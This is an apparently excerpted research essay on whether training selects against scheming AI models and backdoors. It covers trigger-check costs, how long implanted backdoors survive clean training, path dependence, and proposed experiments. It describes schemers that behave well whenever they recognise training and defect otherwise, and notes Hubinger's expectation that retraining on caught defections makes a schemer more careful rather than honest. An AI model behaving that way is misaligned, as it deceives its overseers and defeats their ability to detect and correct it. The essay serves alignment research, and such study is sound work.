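A backdoored classifier works like the schemer with a trigger check. It can do everything the honest network does, and it can also detect the trigger and respond differently. Attacks show that this addition can be very small, but training biased toward short or fast programs should still leave it out unless something rewards it. The post concludes that schemers of this kind are unlikely to arise because of such biases.

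The schemer that reasons could have an advantage because it doesn't need to store the task's goal in its weights. Hubinger also argues that a schemer can work out what its developers want while it runs. Whether training favors it depends on how strongly training prefers short programs to fast ones. The post predicts that training will favor honest programs, because working out a fact by searching requires considering several wrong candidates along the way. This is an intuition supported by an analogy with chess programs, which need exponentially more computing power to match a few years of human improvements to their search methods. The post invites others to measure the trade-off.

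For capable models, the amount a trigger lookup reduces performance isn't necessarily a lower limit on how much scheming would reduce it. A schemer has to reason about its opportunity as well as recognize it, but it could reuse the planning ability and knowledge of how AI training works that its ordinary tasks already require. The language models in the previous section that had to judge whether they were under evaluation are closer to scheming than any image classifier, but the effect of that judgment on their scores is hard to separate from the effect of their training.

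### Small costs and long training

A loss of performance can be too small for a test to detect and still influence training. Suppose that doubling a model's computation raises its accuracy by two percentage points. Losing 0.1% of the computation would then lower accuracy by about 0.003 points, or three answers in 100,000. Most backdoor experiments can't detect a loss smaller than a few tenths of a point, which is roughly 100 times larger than this, so finding no loss of accuracy neither confirms nor refutes Carlsmith's estimate.

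The two-weight example from the second section shows how the size of the loss affects selection. There, the least damaging backdoor lowered the second weight by about 0.99 and raised the clean loss by 0.495. Suppose that the attacker leaves and ordinary training continues. Each step multiplies the remaining change in that weight by 1 − γc, where γ is the learning rate and c is the curvature of the clean loss for that weight. If γ is 0.01, the results are as follows:

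| Curvature | Rise in clean loss from the backdoor | Steps until half the change is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | About 6,900 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

A backdoor that does a hundredth of the damage therefore lasts about a hundred times as long. Whether ordinary training removes it depends on how long that training continues.

Carlsmith thinks that differences as small as 0.1% of computation could be lost in the noise. Some kinds of noise only delay selection. If the random pushes on a weight are independent and each is 1,000 times as strong as the systematic push, the random and systematic totals are equally large after about a million steps, because the systematic total grows in proportion to the number of steps and the random total grows only with its square root. Other influences don't average out this way, such as two that Carlsmith mentions, how much room developers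 give a model for written reasoning and how early they stop training.

If a hidden disposition doesn't affect performance, the outcome of training depends on the starting weights and on inductive bias. Hubinger distinguishes high path dependence, where similar training runs can end in different models because early events determine which goals the model keeps, from low path dependence, where all runs converge on the solution that inductive bias favors. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence and expected training to produce schemers by default in both cases.

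Hubinger did not know how strongly training would favor schemers, and described the possible strength of that preference in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A modest change to the training process might reverse a preference of 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, but with a preference of 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign the process fundamentally.

Inductive bias could also work against a schemer that has already formed. If the schemer does nothing but seek reward during training, the parts of the network that would make it defect never affect its behavior there. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that these parts might gradually disappear, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. Carlsmith similarly says training could preserve the conclusion "do well in training" but remove the goal that led to it.

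Backdoors provide weak evidence that this doesn't happen quickly. Qiu and colleagues' backdoor survived further training on clean film reviews, even though that training repaired the damage to the main task. But the fine-tuning was short. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Over a much longer run, it could erase a disposition that uses weights the main task doesn't need, but not one that shares its weights with the main task.

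Motives can also change after training, and selection during training would not prevent this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that models deployed with limited, short-term motives could develop long-term misaligned ones, for example as copies of a model influence one another through shared text.

### Observations that would change the estimate

The most informative experiment would install a hidden disposition and then test whether further training removes it. Researchers could give one copy of a model a simple trigger lookup and another a disposition that requires reasoning about its situation, then continue ordinary training with no triggered inputs and no reward or penalty for the hidden behavior. Comparing both with a third copy that had the same amount of training but no hidden disposition would show how much each disposition raises the clean loss.

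If the disposition that requires reasoning faded faster, especially where it raised the clean loss most, that would support the argument that training selects against extra reasoning. If both dispositions survived as much training as a commercial model receives, the reply from backdoors would be stronger. The experiment on Kimi in the previous section came close to this test, but its training was short and the researchers had deliberately taught the model the traits that led to the behavior.

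This experiment would show whether a disposition lasts, but not whether it would arise on its own. To test that, researchers would have to train many models from different starting weights, without implanting anything, and count how many developed a hidden disposition. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives an encouraging example of an unintended disposition. A game-playing agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. But the agent's mistake was visible as soon as the coin moved, whereas a schemer would try to behave well in any episode it recognized as training.

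Researchers could also compare the volume of the region around a backdoored network with that around a normal network with the same clean loss. If the backdoored network's region were far smaller, inductive bias would probably work against hidden dispositions even when they don't reduce accuracy. To test Hubinger's claim that a long-term goal helps a model perform better in training, researchers could compare models that know the same amount about their training but differ in whether they have such a goal. If the models with long-term goals learned faster, ordinary training would reward scheming even without an attacker.

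Researchers should not train on the defections they find in these tests. Hubinger expects that a schemer retrained on such examples would become more careful about when it defects rather than more honest. Fewer visible defections would then be poor evidence that the model was no longer disposed to defect.
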